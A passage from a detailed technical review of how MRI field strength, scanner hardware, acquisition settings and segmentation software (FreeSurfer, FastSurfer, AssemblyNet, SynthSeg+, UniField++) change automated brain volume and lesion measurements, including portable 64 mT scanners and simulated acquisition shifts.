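The Saudi study compared the same two scanner makes and sequence types but measured volumes with FreeSurfer instead of FSL-FIRST, the part of FSL that outlines deep brain structures. The table shows the change from 1.5T to 3T in each study's healthy participants.

| Structure | FSL-FIRST, 15 controls | FreeSurfer, 38 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | +5.7% | −6.6% |
| Caudate | +5.0% | +4.1% |
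| Putamen | +5.3% | +13.1% |
| Globus pallidus | +10.4% | +0.1% |

The measured volume of the thalamus changed in opposite directions between 1.5T and 3T in the two studies. Scanner models, settings and participants' ages also differed between the studies, so the program may not be the only reason. Still, applying a correction factor from one study to the other would widen the difference in thalamus volume between field strengths.

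Many of these papers report high reliability alongside large differences. They measure it with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which in its "consistency" form for two scanners is:

ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

B is the variation between people, and E is the variation left after subtracting each person's average and each scanner's average. Adding 2 mL to every 3T volume changes neither B nor E. The accumbens can therefore have an ICC of 0.82 despite being 36% larger at 3T. A high ICC means that people keep roughly the same order on both scanners, and that a linear correction can work if paired scans are available to calculate it. Buchanan and colleagues used 3T values to predict 1.5T values in people left out of the calculation, and removed most of the scanner difference for whole-brain volumes.

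Without such a correction, an offset can distort comparisons between patients and controls. In the study by Chu and colleagues, patients had 2.8 mL less deep grey matter than controls when both groups were scanned at 1.5T, and 3.6 mL less at 3T. Comparing the patients' 3T scans with the controls' 1.5T scans would give a gap of 1.6 mL. The reverse would give 4.8 mL, three times as much, from the same people. (The patients were also about 12 years older, so not all of the gap is due to disease.)

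Lesions are another small target, and in the scans used by Goodkin and colleagues, an automated program found a median lesion volume of 3.38 mL at 1.5T and 6.48 mL at 3T. Human raters also marked more at 3T. One rater, who outlined only lesions that experts had agreed were typical of the disease, had medians of 0.63 mL at 1.5T and 2.25 mL at 3T. Because the human reference also changed with the scanner, a higher Dice score at 3T would not by itself show that a program had become better at finding the true lesions.

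### Scanner differences against a year of atrophy

Bürkle, Nazzal and colleagues (2025), in *Scan-rescan reliability assessment of brain volumetric analysis across scanners and software solutions*, scanned twelve healthy people twice on each of six Siemens scanners, three at 1.5T and three at 3T, and measured brain volumes with seven programs. All the scanners used MP-RAGE. They used AssemblyNet's results on the Prisma, a 3T scanner, as the reference.

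With AssemblyNet, white matter volume was 10 to 15 mL higher on the 1.5T scanners than on the 3T Prisma, or about 2–3% of the Prisma's 462 mL. Grey matter was 2 to 7 mL lower, so total brain volume differed by about 1% at most. The Vida, another 3T scanner, differed from the Prisma by just as much, with total brain volume about 13 mL lower. Measured volumes can therefore differ as much between two 3T scanners from the same manufacturer as between a 1.5T and a 3T scanner.

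Differences between programs were larger. On the Prisma, white matter volume ranged from 20 mL below AssemblyNet's (syngo.via, a Siemens product) to 74 mL above it (FastSurfer). Part of this range comes from how white matter was defined, since the team had to add up several labels, including the brainstem, to get a total for FastSurfer and FreeSurfer. The scanner's effect also varied by program, so one table of scanner corrections would not suit all seven.

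Brain volumes varied far less between repeat scans on the same machine than between scans on different machines. The median coefficient of variation for total brain volume was 0.09% for AssemblyNet and AIRAscore, 0.14–0.20% for four other programs and 0.62% for Vol2Brain. For two scans, a coefficient of 0.14% corresponds to a difference of about 0.2%. Bürkle and colleagues cite a yearly brain volume loss of 0.5–1% in multiple sclerosis. Most of the programs could plausibly detect this if the patient returned to the same scanner, but switching scanners could hide a year's loss or make it look twice as large. The study's affiliations include AIRAmed, which makes AIRAscore. AssemblyNet may have had an advantage because its developers trained it only on Siemens scans.

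The hippocampus shrinks faster in Alzheimer's disease. Macdonald, Leung and colleagues used 1.5T and 3T scans of 18 patients and 18 controls, taken at the start and a year later, in *Automated Template-Based Hippocampal Segmentations from MRI* (2014). The left hippocampus lost about 3–4% of its volume in a year in patients and almost none in controls. At the first visit, the automated method measured an average hippocampal volume in controls of 2.63 mL at 1.5T and 2.54 mL at 3T, a difference of 3.4%. A healthy person who moved from a 1.5T to a 3T scanner between visits could therefore appear to have lost as much tissue as a typical patient loses in a year.

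Field strength may matter little when everyone has the same kind of scan. In the same data, the automated volumes separated patients from controls with an AUC of 0.833 at 1.5T and 0.836 at 3T.

### Reference curves for one field strength

Hospitals often have only one scan of a patient, so software compares the patient's brain volume with a reference curve showing the range in healthy people at each age. If the reference scans came from different scanners from the one used for the patient, an offset of a few per cent can change the result from normal to abnormal, or the reverse.

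Piot, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of reference curves for brain atrophy and analysis of robustness*, built reference curves for brain volume from 3,730 healthy people in 11 datasets, 1,178 scanned at 1.5T and 2,552 at 3T. The 1.5T and 3T curves came from different people, so the study was not paired. The team divided each volume by intracranial volume and flagged anyone below the lower curve as having atrophy. They tested the curves on 255 healthy controls and 219 people with Alzheimer's disease, all aged 65–80. The table shows the share flagged for the left hippocampus.

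| Group and reference curve | FastSurfer | FreeSurfer | AssemblyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, 1.5T curve | 7.45% | 5.10% | 10.59% |
| Controls, 3T curve | 22.75% | 12.16% | 12.6% |
| Alzheimer's, 1.5T curve | 80.37% | 70.78% | 77.17% |
| Alzheimer's, 3T curve | 89.50% | 86.30% | 78.54% |

Of the 255 controls, 231 had 3T scans, so the 3T curve matched most of their scans. It still flagged more healthy people than the 1.5T curve.

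Whether that is a fault depends on how many healthy people should fall below the line. The lower curve, labelled "5th", is the 5% expectile, which differs from the 5th percentile. It is the value at which the shortfalls of everyone below it add up to 5% of all the distances from it. If volumes at a given age follow a normal distribution, the 5% expectile is 1.14 standard deviations below the average, and about 13% of healthy people fall below it. By that standard, the 3T curves for FreeSurfer and AssemblyNet flagged about as many controls as they should. FreeSurfer's 1.5T curve flagged too few controls, and it also flagged fewer patients.

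FastSurfer's 22.75% is well above 13% even with the matching curve. A mismatch in field strength cannot explain the excess, because nearly all the controls and everyone whose scans were used to build the curve were scanned at 3T.

Differences between the datasets are an obvious possible explanation. Seven of the 11 datasets used only one field strength. Six of those used only 3T and supplied 2,067 of the 2,552 people behind the 3T curves. Some datasets recruited mostly teenagers or young adults, while others covered most of adult life. Their scanners and settings also differed. Piot and colleagues tested for a field effect by shuffling the 1.5T and 3T labels among individuals 10,000 times and rebuilding the curves. For FastSurfer and FreeSurfer, the 1.5T and 3T curves differed far more with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. But shuffling labels among individuals also mixes the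 datasets, so any large difference between datasets would give the same result.

Comparing the three programs gives a better clue, because they all measured the same people. If the 1.5T group just had smaller hippocampi, every program should have found a similar gap. After division by intracranial volume, the median difference between the field strengths was 2.5% for AssemblyNet, 9.1% for FreeSurfer and 10.4% for FastSurfer. AssemblyNet might miss some real differences, and it flagged fewer patients than the other two when the team used curves from all the scans combined. But it is unlikely to have missed most of a 10% difference in anatomy, so much of the gap for the other two programs must come from how they respond to the images.

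However, the images differed in more than field strength. The team also analysed scans of nine healthy people who had travelled to 12 centres, all with 3T scanners, and FastSurfer's results again varied more between sites than those of the other programs. In contrast, volumes from the Intera scanner model differed more between its 1.5T and 3T versions than volumes from different models did at the same field strength. This suggests that field strength had an effect, although the two versions scanned different people.

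Paired scans give a rough idea of how much field strength contributes. FreeSurfer's gap was 6.15% before dividing by intracranial volume. Piot and colleagues cite a study of 101 patients by Lee and others in which FreeSurfer's left hippocampal volume differed by 1.89% between field strengths, close to the 1.7% in the Saudi study. If healthy volumes at one age have a standard deviation of about 10%, an offset of 1.9% would lower the share of controls flagged from 12% to about 9%, but the actual share fell to 5%. The rest of the drop could come from differences between the datasets or from dividing by intracranial volume, which widened FreeSurfer's gap to 9.1% and FastSurfer's from 5.6% to 10.4%. In Heinen and colleagues' ten volunteers, FreeSurfer's intracranial volume was lower at 3T, which would widen the gap in the same way.

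Piot and colleagues suggest that AssemblyNet is more consistent because it combines the votes of many networks that process overlapping three-dimensional regions, whereas FastSurfer analyses two-dimensional slices and FreeSurfer relies heavily on image brightness. They did not test this explanation by removing any of these features.

The direction of the error also depends on what the software measures. The team repeated the test with a score that combines the hippocampus, the amygdala and a nearby part of the ventricles. On the left side, the 1.5T curve now flagged more controls than the 3T curve: 40% versus 16% with FastSurfer, 34% versus 15% with FreeSurfer, and 14% versus 5% with AssemblyNet. A hospital using curves from the wrong field strength could therefore miss atrophy with one measure and overdiagnose it with another.

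## Portable low-field scans paired with conventional scans

A portable scanner at 64 millitesla (mT), or 0.064T, has a field 47 times weaker than a 3T scanner's, while 1.5T and 3T scanners differ only by a factor of two. Several groups have scanned the same people on both portable and conventional scanners and run automated segmentation on each scan. Most used the Swoop, a head scanner from the American company Hyperfine. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it for clinical use, according to *MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning* (Khateri, Vasylechko and colleagues, 2025).

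### What changes at 64 mT

The Swoop has a permanent magnet, runs from an ordinary wall socket and can be brought to a patient's bedside. Teams have used portable scanners in moving ambulances and in countries with few conventional machines. *Deep learning of personalized priors from past MRI scans* (Oved, Lena and colleagues, 2025) gives prices of about $1 million per tesla for a conventional scanner and $20,000 to $200,000 for some low-field models.

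The main drawback is noise. If the signal-to-noise ratio rises in proportion to field strength, a 64 mT scan starts with a ratio about 47 times lower than a 3T scan with the same voxels. The Swoop's standard T2-weighted voxels measure 1.5 × 1.5 × 5 mm, so they hold about 11 times as much tissue as a 1 mm cube. Matching a 3T scan with 1 mm voxels would still require about a fourfold improvement, and getting that by averaging would take roughly 17 times as many measurements. In practice, the images stay noisier as well as coarser. Portable scanners also often work without a shielded room, so interference can vary from one location to the next.

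T1 is shorter at 64 mT than at 1.5T, so the scanner needs different settings to produce similar contrast. In *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, Váša, Bennallick and colleagues (2025) found that the T1-weighted sequence in software version 8.6.0 left some signal in the fluid around the brain and dark gaps where tissues meet. The gaps probably appear because, after an inversion pulse, the magnetisation of fluid can still point against the field when that of brain tissue points along it, so the two cancel in a voxel that contains both. Newer software removes the fluid signal.

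Susceptibility should distort the image less at 64 mT, where a field error of one part per million shifts the frequency by only 2.7 Hz. But permanent magnets produce a less uniform field than conventional ones. Hsu, Marchetto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Morphological Brain Analysis Using Ultra Low‐Field MRI* that this can deform the anatomy in the image.

The Swoop also runs a neural network during reconstruction to reduce noise and blur, so even an "original" 64 mT image has already been processed by a model.

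### Which measurements fail first

Váša and colleagues scanned 23 healthy adults aged 20 to 69 on a 3T GE scanner and two identical Swoops. At least one author is affiliated with Hyperfine. For each contrast, they took three thick-slice scans in different directions and combined them into one image with voxels of about 1.5 mm on each side. They segmented 98 structures with SynthSeg+, a program trained on artificial brain images with random contrasts and resolutions so that it would work on any type of scan.

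The study compared volumes with two measures. The ordinary correlation r ignores any constant offset between scanners. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) does not:

CCC = 2 · r · s₁ · s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the volumes on the two scanners, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages. The CCC equals r only if the two scanners give the same average and standard deviation.

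In May 2026 the team published a correction. A coding error had left the axial scan out of the combined images. The team had also used each person's 3T scan to line up the low-field scans before combining them, so the 64 mT images contained information from the scan they were being compared with. The table gives the corrected medians across the 98 structures, using low-field scans lined up with a standard brain template instead.

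| Combined 64 mT image | r with 3T | CCC with 3T | Dice with 3T | Dice between the two Swoops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| T2-weighted | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Volumes measured on T1-weighted images rank people almost as well as those measured on T2-weighted images, but they are much further from the 3T values. Scans from two Swoops of the same model had a Dice score of only about 0.8 with each other (last column), so the change of field strength accounts for just part of the gap between 0.73 and a perfect score of 1. Imperfect alignment of the scans also lowers the Dice scores.

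In the original analysis of the T2-weighted images, the program measured 24.6% more fluid, 4.4% less white matter and 1.5% less cortical grey matter at 64 mT than at 3T. Large voxels that mix tissue with fluid are a plausible cause. The right amygdala had the lowest correlation with 3T, at 0.71, and the fluid outside the cortex had the lowest CCC, at 0.30. Agreement was generally better for larger structures.

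Hsu and colleagues also used SynthSeg+ on combined Swoop scans. They compared these scans from 33 healthy adults with conventional scans taken up to a year earlier, 24 of them at 3T, four at 1.5T and five at 7T. These are their results for T2-weighted images.

| Structure | r | CCC | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| White matter | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Hippocampus | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
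| Lateral ventricles | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

(The CCC for white matter is higher than r, which the formula doesn't allow, so at least one of those two figures must be slightly wrong.)

The low-field and conventional outlines of the hippocampus overlap as well as those of white matter, but hippocampal volume shows the worst agreement. Dice measures how well two outlines overlap within one person, while r and the CCC also depend on how much volumes vary between people. If healthy hippocampi vary little in size, an error of a few per cent can change which of two people appears to have the larger one. Ventricles vary much more, so their volumes still correlate at 0.98 even though the low-field scans overestimated them by about 16%.

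To find out how much of the disagreement came from resolution, the team downsampled the conventional scans to 1.5 mm voxels and segmented them again. The CCC rose from 0.63 to 0.72 for the hippocampus and from 0.89 to 0.94 for grey matter, so resolution explains some of the disagreement. Contrast, noise, distortion and the time between scans could explain the rest.

Repeat scans on the same Swoop gave a coefficient of variation for the hippocampus of 3.0% with T2-weighted images and 4.4% with T1-weighted ones. The coefficient was 0.7% in a separate group of people scanned twice at 3T. With a coefficient of 3%, two scans of an unchanged hippocampus typically differ by about 3–4%. Patients with Alzheimer's disease lost about the same amount in a year in the study by Macdonald and colleagues, so a single follow-up scan on a Swoop could easily miss that loss. Averages over large groups are less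 affected. In the data from Váša and colleagues, the pattern of age effects across brain regions correlated at 0.90 between 64 mT and 3T.

Each Swoop scan took about six minutes, so leaving one out saves time. Hsu and colleagues found that coronal and sagittal T2-weighted scans together gave nearly the same agreement as all three directions for grey matter, white matter and the hippocampus. Váša and colleagues accidentally tested this when a coding error limited their first analysis to the same two directions. Adding the axial scan changed most of the medians by 0.02 or less.

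More recent studies cover diffusion imaging. A Cardiff University study, *Diffusion Tensor MRI and Spherical-Deconvolution-Based Tractography on an Ultra-Low Field Portable MRI* (2025), found strong correspondence between diffusion maps at 64 mT and at high field. *Enhanced Portable Ultra Low-Field Diffusion Tensor Imaging with Bayesian Artifact Correction* (2026) compared scans of 18 people from a newer Swoop (software version 8.8.0) and a 3T Siemens scanner. The low-field scan took 58 minutes, and few acutely ill patients could lie still that long. It had 3.5 mm voxels, against 1.8 mm at 3T, and a b-value of 700 s/mm² instead of 900, so the two sets of maps differ in more than field strength.

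### Three ways to segment a low-field scan

The simplest approach is to run an unmodified high-field program on low-field scans. *Quantifying white matter hyperintensity and brain volumes* (2023) tested this with LST, which outlines white matter hyperintensities, the bright patches on FLAIR images that become more common with age. It reports that LST "completely fails at low field". Hsu and colleagues call 64 mT images incompatible with FreeSurfer by default. But Váša and colleagues cite two studies of children and young adults in which FreeSurfer's tissue volumes agreed well between low and high field, though its estimates of cortical thickness agreed only moderately.

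A program trained on synthetic contrasts, such as SynthSeg+, needs no low-field training data. SynthSeg+ produced all the results in the two tables above. WMH-SynthSeg, which is also trained this way, segments white matter hyperintensities as well as anatomy. On high-field FLAIR scans, its lesion outlines reached a Dice score of 0.62, higher than LST's. For low-field scans, the 2023 paper compared WMH-SynthSeg's lesion volumes with those that LST measured on high-field scans of the same people. That comparison shows only whether the two programs agree on lesion volume, so LST's errors count against WMH-SynthSeg.

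The third approach converts the low-field image into one that looks like a 3T scan and then segments the result. *UniField++* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks for the conversion. The first is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. From ten slices of the low-field scan, it predicts three regions where the conversion is likely to go wrong and writes a plan for each. The team trained it on notes from radiologists who had compared the output of earlier converters with real high-field scans. The second network generates the new image from random noise, guided by the low-field scan and the plans. It passes the three predicted regions through some of its layers more than once.

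Lin and colleagues trained the 64 mT converter on scans of 66 people from three public datasets and tested it on 17 others. One of the datasets covers the 23 volunteers in the study by Váša and colleagues. They ran SynthSeg, an earlier version of SynthSeg+, on the original and converted images. The table shows the average Dice score over 31 structures.

| Image type | Test scans | Original 64 mT | Converted |
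|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted | 17 | 0.537 | 0.780 |
| T2-weighted | 17 | 0.722 | 0.835 |
| FLAIR | 12 | 0.440 | 0.779 |
| Average of the three | | 0.566 | 0.798 |

On the original scans, SynthSeg sometimes labelled large parts of the brain as background, and conversion reduced these errors. The average benefit was 0.23, but it was smallest for T2-weighted images, at 0.11. A hospital that already uses T2-weighted scans for volume measurements would therefore gain much less than the average.

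SynthSeg+ might gain nearly as much from combining scans as from converting them. Using SynthSeg+, Váša and colleagues got median Dice scores of 0.59 to 0.67 from single thick-slice T2-weighted scans and 0.73 from three of them combined. The two studies measured different structures and reported different averages, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. A direct comparison would require running SynthSeg+ on combined and converted scans of the same people.

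All the scores in the UniField++ table used SynthSeg's own output on the real 3T scan as the reference, so they measure agreement with SynthSeg, not with the true anatomy. If SynthSeg left out a tenth of the hippocampus at 3T, a perfect outline of the whole hippocampus on the low-field scan would score 2 × 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.95, while an outline missing the same tenth would score 1.

The studies by Váša and colleagues and by Hsu and colleagues share this limit. Conversion adds another problem because a converter learns what 3T brains usually look like and can fill in unclear areas with typical anatomy. In healthy people, the result will often be close to the truth and will raise the score, even if the low-field scan contained little information about those areas. Filling in typical anatomy would be harmful in a patient with unusual anatomy.

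Lin and colleagues also converted 50 mT scans of 30 patients from Beijing Tiantan Hospital, which had supplied no training data. They compared the results with real 3T scans using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two images match point by point. UniField++ had beaten the next best method by 0.8 decibels on the public T1-weighted scans, but networks designed for sharpening video did slightly better on the hospital's T1-weighted and FLAIR scans. UniField++ still led on the hospital's T2-weighted scans. The team did not test segmentation on these patients, so the Dice gains were measured only on the public datasets.

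### Invented and erased lesions

Khateri and colleagues explain that many different high-resolution images can match the same low-resolution scan. For example, a lesion 1 mm thick that is 30% brighter than its surroundings raises the brightness of a 5 mm slice by only 6%. If the noise is also about 6%, the scan cannot show whether the lesion is there. A converter still has to produce an image with or without the lesion, and which one it produces will depend on what was common in the training data. At least 33 of the 83 people in the three 64 mT datasets were healthy volunteers.

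Lin and colleagues warn that a converter may suppress a small lesion or add something that looks like one. They also saw two competing methods introduce false structures in the Beijing scans. Their planning network is meant to prevent such errors, but its predictions matched the radiologists' list of problems only moderately well, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false predictions) of 0.64. The network can flag the lobes of the brain, the white matter and the ventricles, but not the brainstem or the cerebellum. The study did not compare lesion counts before and after conversion.

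Arnold, Baldassano and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Diagnostic Performance of Ultra-Low-Field MRI*, tested how much lesion information remains at 64 mT. They blurred 3T FLAIR images and added noise to make them resemble Swoop scans, then trained separate networks to detect lesions in the 3T and simulated slices. The AUC barely changed for high-grade brain tumours (0.96 at 3T, 0.95 simulated) or stroke (0.94 for both), but fell from 0.90 to 0.87 for multiple sclerosis. Sensitivity declined for lesions smaller than 4 cm² in the slice (about 2.25 cm across).

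A spherical lesion of that width has a volume of 6 mL, about the total lesion volume of a typical patient at 3T in the study by Goodkin and colleagues. The real limit may be worse, because the simulated images were somewhat sharper than real 64 mT scans and the simulation did not model the change in tissue contrast. But these methods date from 2021, and both scanner software and networks have improved since.

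Oved and colleagues come closest to testing enhancement directly. Their network improves a low-field scan by using an older high-field scan of the same patient, so it risks copying old anatomy into the new image. To test this, they built two models of a head, one with an added "tumour", and scanned the one without it at 3T and the other at 47 mT. The enhanced image showed the tumour even though the 3T scan did not. This is encouraging, but they tested only one artificial lesion, and their network had an earlier high-field scan to work from, whereas UniField++ has only the low-field scan.

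Recent studies have compared low-field and conventional scans in patients. *Portable, Low‐field MRI for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Kimberly, 2025) used LF-SynthSR to convert low-field scans of 45 people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia before running SynthSeg. The low-field and conventional scans were an average of eight months apart. At a loss of 3–4% a year, the hippocampus could shrink by 2–3% in that time, so some of the disagreement between scanners may be real atrophy. The controls were nine years younger on average and came from another hospital, so differences between them and the patients could reflect age and site as well as disease. *Evaluating Volumetric and White Matter Hyperintensity Lesion Measures for Low‐field MRI* (Shimony, Keefe and colleagues, 2025) compares WMH-SynthSeg results at 64 mT and 3T in 19 healthy people and 23 patients receiving antibody treatment for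 Alzheimer's disease. White matter hyperintensities help predict a side effect of that treatment, so a missed or falsely detected lesion could affect a patient's care.

Haemorrhage is a harder case, and neither Arnold and colleagues nor Oved and colleagues tested it. Iron makes old blood look dark on many 3T images, but this darkness should be much fainter at 64 mT. A converter that produces a convincing 3T image would have to either add the darkness based on a weak signal or leave it out. A test would need paired scans of patients with and without confirmed bleeding, and radiologists to count the haemorrhages that conversion removes and the false ones it adds.

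## Experiments that change one setting at a time

Paired scans and hospital comparisons usually change several things at once, so they can't show which one affected a model. Simulations avoid this by recalculating an existing scan with, for example, a shorter TE. To isolate the effect of software, researchers use re-reconstruction, forming two images from the raw data of a single scan with different programs, so even the head position is identical.

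### Echo time and inversion time in lesion scans

Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery magnetic resonance*, started from real FLAIR scans of 20 people with multiple sclerosis. All the scans came from one 1.5T Philips scanner, with a TE of 140 ms and an inversion time (TI) of 2,800 ms. FLAIR follows the spin-echo equation with an extra term for the inversion pulse:

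S = k · PD · (1 − 2·exp(−TI/T1) + exp(−(TR − TE_last)/T1)) · exp(−TE/T2)

TE_last is the time of the last echo in each cycle, which the team approximated as twice the TE. The method has four steps:

1. A segmentation program and expert lesion outlines divide the brain into grey matter, white matter, fluid and lesions. A T1-weighted scan of the same patient helps to estimate how much of each tissue a boundary voxel contains.
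2. Software searches for tissue values, including T1 and T2, that reproduce the contrast between tissues in the real scan.
3. It subtracts the image that the equation predicts from the real one. The remainder, called the texture map, holds noise, artefacts and anything else the equation does not explain.
4. It recalculates the tissue signals with a new TE and TI and adds the texture back.

The team used seven TEs from 84 to 150 ms and seven TIs from 2,200 to 2,900 ms, ranges taken from published and real protocols. They tested all 49 combinations on two lesion segmentation networks, nnU-Net and SegResNet, both trained on public scans from a variety of scanners. The lesion F1 score, which falls when a network misses lesions or marks false ones, was 0.61 for nnU-Net and 0.44 for SegResNet on the original scans. The table gives approximate scores for the four extreme combinations, calculated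 from the curve the team fitted to their results.

| TE / TI (ms) | nnU-Net | SegResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 150 / 2,900 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 150 / 2,200 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 84 / 2,900 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 84 / 2,200 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

(The paper's text describes the scores at both long-TE corners as high, so the figures in the second row may be too low.)

Lesions have a longer T1 and T2 than white matter. A long TE makes them stand out because the signal from white matter fades sooner, while a short TI dims them because they have recovered less since the inversion pulse. Across the tested ranges, nnU-Net loses about as much performance from a short TI as from a short TE, so a hospital that matched only the TE of the training scans could still see a large drop. Posselt and colleagues conclude that TE influences the networks more than TI. That is true per millisecond, but the tested TEs span only 66 ms,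 while the TIs span 700 ms.

The near-zero scores in the last row call for some caution because few hospitals would combine the shortest TE with the shortest TI. The reference outlines also come from the original scans, so they include lesions that may be almost invisible in the simulated ones. The scores therefore don't show how much of the drop a better network could avoid, and no radiologist read the simulated images for comparison.

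To check the simulation, the team scanned ten healthy volunteers at 3T with five combinations of TE and TI, then used the scan with the middle combination to simulate the other four. The simulated brightness was off by 7–9% in grey matter and 12–19% in white matter. Most of the white matter error probably comes from T2, which the method estimated at 69 ms, compared with 94 ms based on the real scans. With the lower value, the equation makes white matter about 14% too dark at a TE of 150 ms and 11% too bright at 84 ms. If the same error occurs in patients' white matter but not in their lesions, the simulation exaggerates the effect of TE on lesion contrast.

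Fluid had the largest errors, at 22–75%. These errors matter most for TI, which operators choose to make fluid dark. The method estimated a T1 of 4,376 ms for the volunteers' fluid, while a separate measurement gave 3,176 ms. At the patients' TR of 11,000 ms, fluid would be darkest at a TI of about 2,670 ms using the higher T1 and 2,100 ms using the lower. The simulated effect of TI is therefore least certain for lesions that border the ventricles.

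Researchers can avoid guessing T1 and T2 by starting from quantitative maps. *Physics-informed brain MRI segmentation* (2020) used maps of 27 people to simulate 121 MP-RAGE images of each, with inversion times from 600 to 1,200 ms in steps of 5 ms. All 121 images shared one reference outline, so a perfect program would measure the same volumes in each. A U-Net, a common type of segmentation network, gave steadier volumes for both tissues with an added branch that takes in the scan settings. *The role of MRI physics in brain segmentation CNNs* (2021) reused these 27 people's data and the original ranges of settings. For spoiled gradient echo images, those ranges were TRs of 15–100 ms, TEs of 4–10 ms and flip angles of 15–75°. A network that takes in the scan settings depends on correct values in the file header, and manufacturers don't all record TR in the same way.

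### Artificial corruption

A simpler approach is to damage finished images without modelling the tissues. Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022), in *ROOD-MRI*, applied 11 kinds of change at five severities to scans that networks had not seen in training. The networks outlined the hippocampus and ventricles on T1-weighted images and white matter hyperintensities on FLAIR. For each change, the team averaged the drop in Dice score over the five severities:

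loss = Σ wₛ · (Dice on clean images − Dice at severity s) / Σ wₛ, with wₛ = (2/3)ˢ

The mildest level counts for 38% of the result and the most severe for 8%. The losses are for a U-Net that scored 0.86, 0.95 and 0.86 on the clean images.

| Change | Hippocampus | Ventricles | Hyperintensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smoothing | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Less contrast between bright tissues | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
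| More contrast between bright tissues | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ghosting (faint repeated outlines) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Random head motion | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Lower resolution in all directions | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Lower resolution in one direction | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Bias field | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Elastic deformation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

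Noise reduced accuracy the most, and the drop was abrupt. When the noise level rose from 16% to 32% of the image's standard deviation, the Dice score fell by at least half in all three tasks. On an example slice, the network marked no hyperintensities from about 32% upwards, although Boone and colleagues report that a trained reader could still outline these lesions at 80%.

Some changes caused false detections rather than missed ones. After smoothing, the U-Net labelled parts of the skull as hyperintensities and the sinuses as ventricles. Ghosting can place a faint copy of the skull over the brain, where it resembles a lesion. A hospital could easily overlook such errors, because a false lesion can offset a missed one and leave the total lesion volume looking normal.

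UNETR, a transformer network that relates distant parts of the image, performed better than the U-Net under noise, smoothing and low resolution. At the most severe smoothing, its Dice score for the ventricles stayed above 0.50, while the U-Net's dropped to 0.04. It also returned far fewer empty outlines. Averaged over all the changes, however, its Dice advantage was only 0.02–0.03. The size of the region that a network processes at once also affected accuracy. In one patient with mild simulated motion, a U-Net trained on 96 mm cubes scored 0.88 for the ventricles, while one trained on 32 mm cubes scored 0.46.

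Training on corrupted images helped most. Adding strong noise to one in ten training images reduced the loss that noise caused in the hippocampus network from 0.38 to 0.01, but networks were robust only up to the noise level in their training images. With all 11 changes in the training set, the average loss fell from 0.12 to 0.03 for the hippocampus and from 0.18 to 0.08 for hyperintensities. Because the test used the same 11 changes, these gains don't show that the networks would work on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

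The ranking in the table also depends on how strong each change was. Boone and colleagues chose the severities by eye, because few studies have measured how much scanners differ in each respect. A milder noise scale would have moved noise down the list.

The contrast changes have a different weakness, in that they never change the order of tissues from dark to bright. They raise each brightness value, scaled from 0 to 1, to a power γ, which stretches one end of the scale and squeezes the other. A longer TE can change the order of tissues, as it does for grey and white matter at 1.5T in the worked example. A network could therefore pass this test at every severity and still fail on scans where the brightness order of two tissues is reversed.

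### Learning the effect of settings from file headers

In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) trained networks to learn how images vary with the settings in their headers, instead of using an equation or a fixed list of corruptions. They collected 169,634 brain scans of 40,005 people from two London hospital trusts and sorted them into 1,415 groups with similar scanners and settings. They then trained a network to give scans in the same group similar codes, even when the scans showed different people. This pushes the network to leave anatomy out of the code and keep only the scanner's contribution. The team calls the result the contrast code.

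Another network reduces a scan to an anatomical map, then redraws the image using the contrast code of a different scan or header. A third generates new brain images to match requested settings. In principle, these networks could create test images for any protocol in the archive, including sequences too complicated to model with a simple equation.

To test whether the generator had learned MRI physics, the team changed TE or TR while holding the other settings and the random starting noise fixed. As TE rose from 10 to 140 ms, grey and white matter faded faster than fluid. As TR rose from 10 to 10,000 ms, fluid went from dark to bright. The signal equation predicts both changes. But grey and white matter stayed fairly bright at the shortest TRs, where almost no signal should remain. The team suggests that scanners' automatic brightness scaling hides this loss in the training images.

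A learned generator also gives less control than an equation. In a hospital archive, a short TR usually comes with a short TE and particular sequences. If someone requests a new TR alone, the generator may also change features that normally accompany it, and there is no formula to inspect to rule this out.

Tests of the anatomical maps gave mixed results. In 53 people with at least three types of scan, tissue volumes varied less between scan types on the maps than on the original images (coefficient of variation 0.161 versus 0.279). The overlap between the outlines did not improve (Dice 0.582 on the maps versus 0.608 on the original images). Avci and colleagues also trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease on Siemens scans and tested them on GE scans. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of patients and controls classified correctly, was 0.65 with the maps and 0.60 with ordinary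 images, a difference that was not statistically significant. The GE group had only 39 patients, so the difference equals about four more correct diagnoses if the results for controls stay the same.

The method does not fully separate anatomy from scanner effects. In the volunteers of the ON-Harmony dataset, scanner hardware accounted for 13.7% of the variation in the original images and 11.0% of the variation in the maps. The team warns that the method also only partly separates disease from contrast, so a redrawn scan could lose signs of disease.

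### When several properties change together

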